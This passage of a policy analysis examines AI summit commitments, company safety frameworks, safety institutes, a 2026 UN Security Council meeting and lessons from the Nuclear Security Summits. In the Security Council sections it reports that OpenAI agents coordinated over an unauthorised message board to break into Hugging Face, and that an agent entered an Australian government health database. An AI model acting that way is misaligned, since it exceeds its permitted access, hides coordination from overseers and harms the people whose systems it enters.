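The promises made at the AI summits are easier to check because the Seoul commitments named the companies and gave them until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such policies when they signed. The earliest dates from September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR (2025) counted twelve companies with policies by March 2025, so nine had published their first in about ten months, several of them in the last days before the Paris summit.

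The number of published frameworks was still twelve that December, although 20 companies had signed by then. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework.

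This timing is better evidence of a summit's influence than anything in NETmundial's record. Without a common deadline, the big American developers might still have copied their rivals eventually, but Naver in South Korea, G42 in the Emirates and Cohere in Canada would probably not all have published within the same few months.

The twenty signatories would receive twelve full marks, two partial marks and six failures if the Toronto method were applied to publication alone. Their overall score would be 65 per cent, not far below the G20's average.

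### What the frameworks commit companies to

Companies score much lower when reviewers assess what the documents contain. In February 2025 The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original sixteen signatories had not fully kept the promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

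Low scores are partly to be expected when a young industry is judged by the standards of an older one. But a company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so impossible standards are not the only reason for the low scores. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which was the main part of the Seoul promise. Many used phrases such as "may consider" when discussing a pause in development. The researchers assessed only what companies had written, and a company may do more or less than its framework describes.

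The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Anthropic replaced a pledge to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors did. At Seoul, companies had promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, and they made no exception for cases in which a competitor went ahead.

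As Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes, the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk, and several of its seven reviewers share its concerns. Its grades therefore deserve some caution. The changes to the pause pledges are easier to check because the companies published both the old and the new wording.

According to the same index, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework more than a year after the deadline. Mistral told Axios that the index penalised companies that release their models openly, since customers then add their own safety controls. That may be a fair complaint about the grades, but Mistral's models were already open when it promised a framework at Seoul.

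It is hardest to establish whether the frameworks have changed what companies do. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic and Meta as having implemented most of their safeguards, but its listing for Anthropic is based on the company's own survey answer.

The earlier pledges that the White House obtained in 2023 ran into the same difficulty. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores 16 companies on what they had disclosed, and the average is 53 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting their models' weights, the files that anyone would need to copy a model. Some of these companies may have good security that they don't describe in public, but outsiders can't distinguish them from companies with poor security, which is a serious flaw in a promise meant to reassure outsiders.

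### The governments' own promises

Governments did less well than companies on one promise. The Paris statement contained none of the shared risk thresholds that ministers had planned at Seoul. By then the host had chosen broader themes, and the ministers had made no single body responsible for the work.

The safety institutes have lasted, under other names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later that year (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). It has since changed its name again, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its current duties. According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

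Testing has continued through the centre's changes of name. In May 2026 the centre announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and the Miami Herald reported that the centre had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. This is close to what governments and companies agreed at Bletchley. But the centre's duties now also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries, which the Bletchley agreement did not cover.

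It is less clear whether anyone uses or sees the results. In June 2026 Senator Budd of North Carolina wrote to two White House officials about reports of an order to stop publishing the centre's findings on advanced models, and urged them to allow publication where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The centre has since listed at least one assessment, of a Chinese model that came out on 16 June. The centre's tests seem to have had little influence on the Commerce Department's decision that month to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

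The Seoul leaders' plan for an international network of institutes was also carried out. The network began in November 2024 and has ten members, including Kenya, Japan, the EU and the United States (UK AISI, 2026). China and India are not members. After a meeting in San Diego, the members removed "safety" from the network's name and made Britain its coordinator. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the British government presented this as a new focus on the science of measuring and evaluating AI. The narrower technical purpose may be why the United States has stayed in the network despite refusing to sign the Paris statement.

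The institutes might have been created without the summits, since each government had its own reasons to want one. Britain announced its institute the week before the Bletchley meeting and the United States announced its own on the day the meeting opened, so the summit may have hurried both announcements. The network is more clearly a product of the summits, because the leaders at Seoul proposed it and it began six months later.

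The scientific report has the clearest link to a summit, because a summit host commissioned it. The group led by Yoshua Bengio has kept working since. Wiggin, a law firm, notes that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, was the second full edition, after one in January 2025. Without the summit, somebody would probably still have assessed the science of AI risk, as the UN's Panel now does, but they are unlikely to have had a draft ready by May 2024.

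No official body tracks all these promises. Velasco and colleagues find in their July 2026 update that the summit series still relies on an ad hoc secretariat. Non-profits have done nearly all the checking of the Seoul commitments. They do it well, but a company can ignore them with few consequences.

### When a law takes over

Some of what companies promised at Seoul is now law. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must manage severe risks, and they can show they comply by following a code of practice. Companies that sign the code must give regulators a safety framework. Mistral has signed, so regulators may see a framework that the public can't.

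California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their frameworks. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. New York will require large developers to publish frameworks from January 2027, and an Illinois law will require independent audits from 2028.

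Velasco and colleagues say that the European code built on the summit commitments. The AI Act itself did not, since EU governments gave it final approval on the day the Seoul summit opened. Three months before Seoul, a California senator introduced an earlier bill requiring safety protocols, and the governor vetoed it that September. Lawmakers were thus already working on such rules before the summit. Seoul gave them existing documents to refer to and an answer to companies that called the requirement impractical, since many of them had already agreed to it.

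Legal force could also make companies' safety frameworks worse, because a company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to keep the wording vague. The Future of Life Institute found that companies still rarely express thresholds in numbers, although they had been updating their frameworks as legal deadlines approached. A law would have to specify what a framework must contain, as well as require companies to have one.

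Companies are still making voluntary pledges. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that six American companies signed a White House accord on AI safety practices on 29 September 2026. Five of them had signed the Seoul commitments at the summit, and the sixth, Nvidia, joined later.

### Who checks the standing forums?

Nobody is responsible for checking what happens to the IGF's messages. The messages rarely assign a task to a named organisation, so they can't be scored the way the Toronto analysts score the G7. The UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development reviews progress on the WSIS agreements every year, but it relies heavily on what UN agencies and governments report about their own work.

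The co-chairs' summary of the first Global Dialogue has the same problem. It lists four areas of "emerging convergence", but the General Assembly did not ask anyone to report on what governments have done about them. Participants could raise the subject in New York in May 2027. The common understandings that governments are due to negotiate there would be easier to check if they said who should do what.

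A standing UN process can still deliver what governments promise. In the Global Digital Compact, governments promised the AI panel and dialogue, and asked the General Assembly's president to appoint two diplomats to negotiate the details during that session. Both bodies existed within a year, and each had finished its first piece of work by July 2026. At Tunis, by contrast, governments left nobody clearly in charge of delivering "enhanced cooperation", and it has led to almost nothing.

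### What carried the promises through

Deadlines helped mainly when they applied to a specific party. The companies and ministers that made promises in Seoul had the same deadline, the Paris summit. Most of the companies produced something, since each would have had to explain its own failure. The ministers had promised jointly, so no single government had to answer for the missing thresholds.

The next meeting also mattered, but for a surprisingly short time. Hardly any signatory that missed the Paris deadline seems to have caught up by the New Delhi summit, where the frameworks were no longer a main subject. Summits are good at producing a document by a set date, but keeping its promises takes years, and by then the host, the theme and sometimes the government have changed.

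The work that lasted was supported by an institution with its own staff and a reason to continue. ICANN and its community had two years to write the IANA plan, and a contract that the US government could allow to expire. The AI institutes have budgets from their own governments, which is probably why their network has survived since it dropped "safety" from its name. Pledges to hold back a dangerous model have had no such support. Companies wrote, interpreted and rewrote these pledges themselves, and no regulator could challenge their decisions until the new laws took effect.

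## What does a crisis make possible, and what does it distort?

The main argument for calling a summit quickly is that governments frightened by a crisis may stay willing to agree for only a few months, while institutions need years to carry out an agreement. The objection is that a text written in alarm tends to suit whoever already had a plan, and to address the emergency that has just happened.

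### The theory of the open window

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known version of the argument in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of health and transport policy in Washington. He observed that the problems officials worry about, the proposals specialists work on and the political mood usually develop separately. A "policy window" opens when an urgent problem, a workable proposal and a favourable mood coincide. An accident, a scandal or an election can open one. The window soon closes, because leaders feel they have dealt with the problem, give up after failing to, or have to respond to something else.

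Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examined "focusing events", sudden and fairly rare harmful events that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time. Officials and industries therefore lose their usual chance to play down a problem before anyone else hears of it. Birkland found that these events do more to change policy where an organised group is ready to use them. American earthquake policy had such a group, of scientists and engineers, while hurricane policy largely lacked one.

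The objection to haste comes from the same research. Kingdon found that people often have a solution for years and wait for a problem to attach it to, and rarely design one after a problem appears. The Patriot Act, which President Bush signed 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, contained surveillance powers that the Justice Department had wanted long before the attacks. Haste also ties rules to the details of one event. After a man tried to blow up an airliner with a bomb in his shoe, American airport security made passengers take off their shoes until 2025.

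An old proposal can be a good one, because specialists who have argued about it for ten years may have found most of its faults. But the groups with a plan ready are often those that can afford to keep staff working on it between crises.

### How quickly did each response come?

| Response | Trigger | Meeting | Months to meeting | Agreed text | Months to text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
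| NETmundial | First Snowden report, 5 June 2013 | 23 April 2014 | 11 | 24 April 2014 | 11 |
| UN General Assembly resolution on privacy | The same | Regular session, from 17 September 2013 | 3 | 18 December 2013 | 6 |
| Bletchley Park summit | Open letter calling for a pause in AI development, 22 March 2023 | 1 November 2023 | 7 | 1 November 2023 | 7 |
| Global Dialogue | Global Digital Compact, 22 September 2024 | 6 July 2026 | 21 | Due in May 2027 | 31 |

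These figures depend heavily on which event is treated as the trigger. Brazilians learned only in September 2013 that the NSA had targeted their president, and NETmundial met less than eight months later. If the alarm over chatbots began with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the Bletchley summit came eleven months later. By this count, the two summits were about equally fast. Once it had decided to act, Britain needed less time than Brazil, holding its summit just under five months after announcing it in June 2023.

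The Compact was a different sort of trigger, a promise rather than a shock. It too followed the alarm of 2023, and Guterres convened his advisory body on AI that October, shortly before the Bletchley summit. The first Dialogue came more than three years after the open letter. Governments spent eleven of the 21 months between the Compact and that meeting negotiating the resolution that created the Dialogue and the Scientific Panel. They will not have to repeat that work, so the UN could respond faster to the next alarm, though the Dialogue's mandate provides for only one short meeting a year.

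A standing body can act faster than a summit. Brazil and Germany proposed the General Assembly's privacy resolution, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote four months before NETmundial opened. They could move fast because the Assembly was already in session, with delegates present and rules for adopting a text. A standing body is slow when governments must first create it, or when they disagree.

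Britain used both kinds of meeting in 2023. In July, during its presidency, the UN Security Council held its first formal debate on AI, less than four months after the open letter and more than three months before Bletchley. The United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence* records the debate. It let governments state their positions, but Britain relied on its own summit to get an agreed text.

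### Did the alarm distort the results?

NETmundial seems to be a clear case of people applying an old solution to a new problem. After Snowden's disclosures, the technical bodies called for loosening ICANN's ties to the US government. This revived a dispute from 2003, but loosening those ties would not have curbed NSA surveillance. The drafters in São Paulo wrote in detail about ICANN and the IGF, while the passage on surveillance was weaker than many participants wanted, partly because of a late American request. The summit had a modest lasting influence on how other meetings consult people and, perhaps, on the IANA handover.

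Preparation doesn't fully explain this, because privacy campaigners were prepared too. In July 2013 a coalition of civil society groups finished a set of principles, begun the year before, for keeping surveillance within human rights law. But the governments doing the spying would have had to accept them. ICANN's request required a much smaller concession from Washington, since the US government had announced the handover before the meeting opened.

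The United States and its closest intelligence partners also got the General Assembly's privacy resolution weakened before they let it pass, so haste was not the only reason NETmundial's surveillance text suffered. The Assembly was better at following up. Its resolution asked the UN's human rights chief for a report, and governments returned to the subject in later sessions, whereas NETmundial had no follow-up meeting until 2024.

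The AI summits show a different pattern. In the spring of 2023 people worried about AI's effects on jobs, propaganda and cheating in schools, as well as loss of control over AI. Britain chose to focus the first summit, at Bletchley, on extreme risks, which a small group of researchers and companies had worked on for years. Anthropic published its safety policy about six weeks before the summit, and at Seoul the following May other companies promised to write similar documents. That fits the claim that a crisis favours the prepared. But the extreme risks that prompted the first summit stayed at the centre of its declaration, and lost that place only as later hosts chose broader themes.

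In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs called this kind of decline the "issue-attention cycle". The public discovers a problem with alarm, then realises what solving it would require, and gradually loses interest. Downs added that institutions founded while interest is high usually survive the decline. The AI testing institutes and Bengio's scientific report have survived, and both still deal with the risks that worried people in 2023. Britain could start them with its own money, but Brazil had no power to reform American intelligence. The summits may also have changed subject because their hosts had different interests and the United States changed its government in January 2025.

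### The July 2026 break-in reaches the Security Council

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event almost exactly. On 23 September the Security Council met to discuss the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The Center on International Cooperation describes this as the Council's first meeting specifically on those risks.

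Both the subject and the speakers were unusual. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel, briefed the Council along with the heads of three companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported that Altman told the Council, "We could lose control of the future to AI."

According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting them. Altman wanted international standards for measuring what models can do, fast incident reports, and secure channels for governments and experts to warn one another of new threats. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also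 proposed ways for states to verify what the most advanced models can do.

The main powers did not agree on any of this. President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create new global structures. Russia's delegate wanted each state to decide its own controls, and any dialogue to be between governments and by consensus, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against technology blocs that force other countries to take sides, and promoted openly released models, which Chinese companies mostly rely on to compete.

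The session was a briefing, a format for statements rather than decisions, and news reports from the day mention no resolution or joint text. It mainly publicized the problem and the companies' proposals.

### Would the Council have met anyway?

The Security Council probably would have met on AI even without a crisis, though perhaps with a different agenda. The United States had chaired a ministerial briefing on the subject in December 2024, according to a United Nations transcript. South Korea held another debate on 24 September 2025, almost exactly a year before the 2026 meeting, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). France, which convened the 2026 meeting as that month's Council president, had already shown interest by supporting a joint statement on AI and peace that Slovenia initiated in December 2025, as the Stimson Center's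 *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* notes.

The July incident more plausibly changed the theme and the guest list. The obvious reason to invite Delangue is that his company was the victim, although he might have come anyway as head of the best-known platform for open models. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) reported that Altman's attendance had been announced only the week before.

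There had been other alarms by then. In early September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a grave warning about AI, and Amodei responded with an essay saying that the industry might need to slow down. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. The disclosure came too late to have caused the meeting, but it made the speeches harder to dismiss. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly that month. Four years earlier it had come up in five, and one summer's events can't explain so large a rise.

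A crisis can put a subject on the agenda without changing the position of the government whose consent matters most. There is little sign that the incident changed the US position. Kratsios had given the Council much the same message in September 2025, ten months before the break-in, when he rejected any UN control over American AI policy, according to the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*.

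The companies made better use of the occasion than most governments. *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that two days before the meeting, OpenAI called on the United States to lead an international coalition on AI standards. The company whose agents had carried out the break-in therefore came to the Council with a plan for the rules. Critics of haste would predict this, but it doesn't prove bad faith. A duty to report incidents would apply to OpenAI too, and it would address a real failure, because Australia learned of the intrusion into its database only months afterwards, according to *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026). A better reason for scepticism is that OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models within a week of first urging the industry to pace itself.

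The two leading AI powers reached their only new agreement, a narrow deal on AI incidents, outside the Council. Washington had been exploring a hotline with Beijing before the meeting. The Trump administration could accept such a deal probably because it needs no vote and creates no international body.

### A king's guest list

On 17 September, six days before the Council met, King Charles hosted AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland. The guests included Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar and Britain's AI minister. The King asked them to consider the "fundamental principles" that should guide the technology, and whether "we need sufficient means of control before it is all too late", according to *The king and AI* (Chan, 2026).

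Chan presents the gathering against the background of Coxon's resignation and the argument over slowing down. Those events are unlikely to have caused it either, since the palace would have had only about a week to bring the head of Nvidia to Ayrshire. Public accounts don't establish whether the organisers began planning before or after the July break-in.

The gathering led to the ten Dumfries House Principles, which the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs, developed in confidential talks with the participants and published on 4 December. *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among those involved, along with people from government, universities and charities.

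The principles state that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, that humans should stay accountable where the stakes are highest, and that people should share the benefits and burdens fairly. They also call AI an essential engine of human progress, and a king's endorsement of that claim is useful to AI companies. Ditchley says the principles are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

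The principles appeared eleven weeks after the gathering. Ditchley could work that quickly because few people took part and nobody had to take on an obligation. At Seoul, companies had promised to publish something by a set date, but press accounts of the new principles mention no deadline and no task for a named company. Because the talks were confidential, outsiders can't tell who asked for which wording.

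### The Manchester Compact

In January 2027, Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 22 September 2026 Burnham, the prime minister, was planning to use the presidency to broker a global agreement on AI. His foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, repeated the plan at the Security Council on 23 September.

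On 30 November Burnham named it the Manchester Compact and outlined its content. It would cover people's ability to intervene in AI systems, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reported that he hopes leaders will approve it at their summit in Manchester. It is still a proposal with no agreed text.

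In November, Burnham attributed his announcement to a letter he had received the day before from Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, that this appeared to be speeding up development, and that nobody knew whether AI would eventually improve itself without human involvement (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). In about ten weeks, the main worry had moved from agents that break into other people's computers to AI that builds AI. The July incident may well have strengthened Burnham's interest in a deal, and incident reporting is the part of the Compact most relevant to it. But Britain was going to hold the presidency anyway, and the announcement responded to a newer concern.

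Preparation mattered here too. Liam Byrne, the member of Parliament who published the transcript, says that Burnham picked up many principles from a committee report on AI safety released two weeks earlier. Byrne calls the report "ours", so he has an interest in saying this, but the timing makes it believable.

The Compact faces the same obstacle as the proposals to the Council. G20 leaders normally adopt their declarations by consensus, so American opposition could block a joint text or strip it of substance. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, mentions American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. The "coalition of the willing" in its headline would let Britain go ahead with fewer countries, but would probably leave out the United States, where most of the leading developers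 are based. Failure would also do more damage at home because Britain has put an international agreement ahead of its own AI law, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports.

### A standing body that can meet within a day

The Security Council could have met in July instead of waiting until September. The UN Charter requires it to be able to function continuously, so each of its 15 members keeps a representative in New York at all times, and any of them can ask for a meeting. Waiting gave France the presidency and an audience of foreign ministers who were in New York for the General Assembly, but it delayed the meeting by about two months. Even then, the public notice was short. Journal du Net's *Le Conseil de sécurité de l'ONU devrait se réunir la semaine prochaine* (2026) was still describing the meeting as expected on 15 September.

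In 2001 the Security Council showed how fast a permanent body can act. It condemned the attacks of 11 September the next day. On 28 September, 17 days after the attacks, it adopted resolution 1373, which required every UN member to make financing terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' assets, and set up a committee to check that they did. No summit described so far has produced binding rules.

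Resolution 1373 also has the faults critics of haste would expect. The Council took many of the rules on financing from a 1999 treaty that only four countries had ratified, so rules that few states had accepted suddenly bound all of them. It did not define terrorism, which let governments use the new powers against domestic opponents. Yet the system set up under the resolution has lasted. The Council met in September 2026 to mark 25 years since the attacks, and members were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years after reportedly tense talks, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

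Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, argued at the AI meeting that the Council should not wait for a collapse before organising a common defence. But any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. The United States wanted binding rules in 2001, when it was the victim, but opposed new international controls on AI in 2026, when the agents belonged to an American company.

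## Can a summit and a standing forum work together?

A summit can get governments to promise something by a set date, and a standing body can keep the work going for years afterwards. There are four main ways to combine them:

- A summit hands its text to a standing body. NETmundial's participants did this on a small scale when they recommended that the next IGF discuss net neutrality.
- A summit series acquires a small secretariat, which keeps records and follows up promises as the hosts change.
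- A standing forum gains the power to draft texts. The Global Dialogue will have a limited version of this power in May 2027, when governments are due to negotiate common understandings.
- A permanent scientific panel reports to both kinds of meeting, so that they at least argue from the same evidence.

Governments have tested the handover most fully, in a series of summits on nuclear terrorism.

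### The Nuclear Security Summits

From 2010 to 2016, leaders of about 50 countries met four times to discuss how to keep uranium and plutonium away from terrorists. They met twice in Washington and once each in Seoul and The Hague. Holgate, who led the American preparations, writes in *The Nuclear Security Summits* that experts already knew how to protect these materials, but leaders lacked the will to make hard and often expensive decisions. President Obama wanted a group small enough for a real discussion, so his officials worked outside the UN and designed their own procedures.

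At the nuclear security summits, American diplomats pressed each leader to bring a "house gift", a national pledge such as giving up a stock of highly enriched uranium. Groups of willing countries also made joint pledges, called "gift baskets", on subjects such as transport security. No pledge needed the consent of the whole summit, and the organisers did not rely on a joint communiqué. The Council on Foreign Relations commentary *Nuclear Security Summits Welcoming Strangers Bearing Gifts* describes this approach as a pragmatic way to let each country contribute what it could.

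Countries made 935 national commitments over the four Nuclear Security Summits. *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World* (Neakrase, 2026) reports that fifteen countries gave up their civilian stocks of weapons-usable material. *The controversial legacy of the Nuclear Security Summit* (Matchett, 2018) puts the total removed from civilian use at more than 1,500 kilograms, enough for dozens of bombs. *Some reflections on nuclear security diplomacy* argues that, until 2016, the prospect of meeting again soon made governments answer for their promises.

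### The handover

In the White House's *Nuclear Security Summit 2016 Communiqué* (2016), the leaders ended the summit series and passed its work to five existing bodies: the UN, the IAEA, Interpol and two smaller coalitions against the spread of nuclear and other dangerous materials. The summit's governments would voluntarily carry out an action plan for each body.

The plan for the IAEA shows how little a summit can decide for another organisation. In the White House's *Nuclear Security Summit 2016 Action Plan* (2016), governments promised some things they could do themselves, such as sharing more information through the agency's existing database of lost and stolen material. For much of the rest, they promised only to "advocate" measures by the agency, such as a method for reporting cyber-attacks on nuclear sites. More than 100 of the agency's members had not attended the summit, and they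 had a say in whether the agency took any of these measures.

In the White House's *Joint Statement on Sustaining Action To Strengthen Global Nuclear Security* (2016), 39 governments, Interpol and the UN set up a Nuclear Security Contact Group. Senior officials would meet every year alongside the IAEA's General Conference to check on earlier commitments, and could recommend another summit. Any country that shared the group's goals could join. In *Descending From the Summit*, Tobey (2016) thought the contact group was among the summits' innovations that would probably last.

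### What faded without the leaders

The contact group struggled to attract senior officials and went dormant during the pandemic. The IAEA's ministerial conferences on nuclear security continued, but in 2024 ministers failed for the first time to agree on a declaration. Holgate says the organisers had hoped that diplomats at the IAEA would reflect their leaders' consensus, but that they did not. Only two countries have given up their weapons-usable material since 2016.

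The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the American non-profit where Neakrase works, regularly scores countries on nuclear security. It found substantial improvements from 2012 to 2018 and a sharp slowdown after that, which NTI (2020) links to the end of the summits. The timing gives this some support, because relations between the United States and Russia had already broken down in 2014 without stopping the improvement, and the pandemic began only towards the end of the slow period. But the countries that found it easiest to give up their weapons-usable nuclear material had probably done so by 2016, which would have slowed progress anyway. By 2023, according to NTI, 11 of the 22 countries that still held such material had regressed on measures to reassure others, such as hosting peer reviews.

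The work that survived was backed by a treaty or a willing government. An amendment to the treaty on protecting nuclear material came into force in May 2016, after the summits had encouraged many countries to ratify it. The treaty's members agreed on an outcome document in 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Three of the gift baskets are still active. Belgium and the United States lead the one on insider threats, Britain leads the one on transport, and Norway leads the one on reducing the use of highly enriched uranium.

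Although the 2024 conference failed, more than 70 countries backed a statement by its co-presidents, and smaller groups issued two joint statements on nuclear energy. Governments at the IGF or the Global Dialogue could do the same when they can't all agree, because countries that sign a joint statement speak only for themselves.

### Resentment in Vienna

Another problem with the handover began with the guest list. American officials first planned for 20 to 25 countries, but by 2016 the summits had 53. CSIS's *Lessons from the Nuclear Security Summit* reports that some participants found the group too large for substantive discussion, while countries that weren't invited still resented being left out.

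Countries that were not invited to the summits still had seats at the IAEA in Vienna. Rafael Grossi, who later became head of the agency, said in 2016 that delegates there could not even mention the summits, because someone from an uninvited country would object. Governments brought three of the main gift baskets to the IAEA for others to sign, but Matchett found that by 2018 only one had a signature from any uninvited country.

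Holgate told Matchett that open invitations would have brought in only about ten more countries. The pledges did not require consensus, so these countries could not have blocked them. The organisers therefore gained little by excluding these countries, and made the later handover harder.

### The Oxford plan for the AI summits

The AI summits have no equivalent of the IAEA to take over their work. In a January 2025 memo led from the University of Oxford, Velasco and colleagues proposed making the series itself more permanent, but without a treaty:

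- The series would split into a core track for leading AI countries and companies and a wider track on AI in the public interest.
- The past, present and next hosts would form a "troika" and plan together. The core group would choose hosts two years ahead from countries that bid, and hosting would rotate among regions.
- A small staff would stay on from one summit to the next, alongside a team that each host appointed.
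- Ministers and technical experts would meet between the annual summits to check progress on earlier promises and discuss new science.
- The organisers would keep in regular contact with the UN, share information and coordinate dates.

The memo stops short of a full secretariat because one would be expensive and governments might not trust it if they objected to where it was based. China, for example, does not belong to the OECD, so it might object to a secretariat there. Velasco and colleagues also worry that too many rules would discourage presidents and prime ministers, who are more willing to host a summit they can shape.

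The core track could repeat the mistake of the nuclear summits. The memo suggests 15 countries and the EU as possible members, and none of the 15 is in Africa or Latin America. Switzerland, the next host, is not on the list either. Only core members could host, so the plan might have ruled Switzerland out, even though the memo recommends neutral venues.

Matchett's alternative for nuclear security was to admit any country that accepted a set of principles. For AI, a government might join the core track by agreeing to report incidents or support independent testing. That would keep the group focused without requiring its members to have a large AI industry.

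### What had changed by July 2026

The memo called for naming the next three hosts and starting to set up a secretariat within six months. Eighteen months later, Velasco and colleagues found that the series had grown and governments had announced hosts up to 2028. But the series still relied on informal arrangements, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat, which they believe limits its long-term effect on policy. They renewed their call for two tracks, a more durable secretariat and technical meetings between summits.

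Successive summit hosts appear to be forming an informal troika. India helped Switzerland prepare its bid, and Digital Watch reports that the Swiss president looked forward to working with the United Arab Emirates, the 2028 host. According to the Global Network Initiative, the Swiss communications office told a workshop in May 2026 that it was considering how to institutionalise the summit series without duplicating the Global Dialogue.

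Outside groups may do part of a secretariat's job. Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by several large AI companies, promised in *Building Momentum* to track commitments from all the summits. This work is useful, but those companies made some of the commitments, so other groups should check them too.

### One scientific report or two?

A shared scientific panel would be easier to arrange than a shared secretariat, because Yoshua Bengio already leads the report that began at Bletchley Park and co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel. Tanner and colleagues write that experts saw forums increasingly agreeing about AI's risks, partly because the two reports identify many of the same risks.

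Merging the reports would save experts' time and give small governments one document to read. But the United States voted against the Panel's membership and might ignore a joint report under the UN's name. Keeping the reports separate also means two groups of scientists can catch each other's mistakes. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* noted that there had been little public discussion of how such efforts should fit together. The Panel could serve both kinds of meeting without a merger, since its co-chairs could present their findings at the Geneva summit, much as Bengio briefed the Security Council.

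### Should they be combined at all?

Some people would rather keep the summits small and separate from the UN. Gary Samore, who worked on the nuclear summits in the Obama administration, told Matchett that he wanted to focus on "the countries that really count". Speed is another reason. Henry de Zoete, who led Britain's work on the Bletchley summit, argued after the Paris meeting that the world needed an AI summit every six months because companies were releasing new models every quarter (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *AIGI Spring Newsletter*). The series has since slowed. New Delhi came a year after Paris, and Geneva will come 16 months after that.

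Staying outside the UN may also make it easier to involve the United States, which rejects global regulation of AI. But it does not guarantee American support, as the US showed when it refused to sign the Paris statement.

The Global Dialogue is not ready to replace the summits, though some could reasonably want to fold them into it. Every country can attend the Dialogue, and a single annual meeting would save small foreign ministries time and money. Latin American participants at the May workshop called "summit proliferation" a governance problem in itself. But the Dialogue has only two days a year, no budget of its own and no certain future after 2027. Only governments will approve its common understandings, so companies would still need somewhere else to make promises in their own names.

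A looser arrangement would let many bodies compete, with the UN only coordinating them. It would require no new treaty and would not depend on any one body succeeding. But the UN has no authority to make the G7 and China's WAICO coordinate their work, and governments can exploit the gaps between them.

### Shopping for a forum

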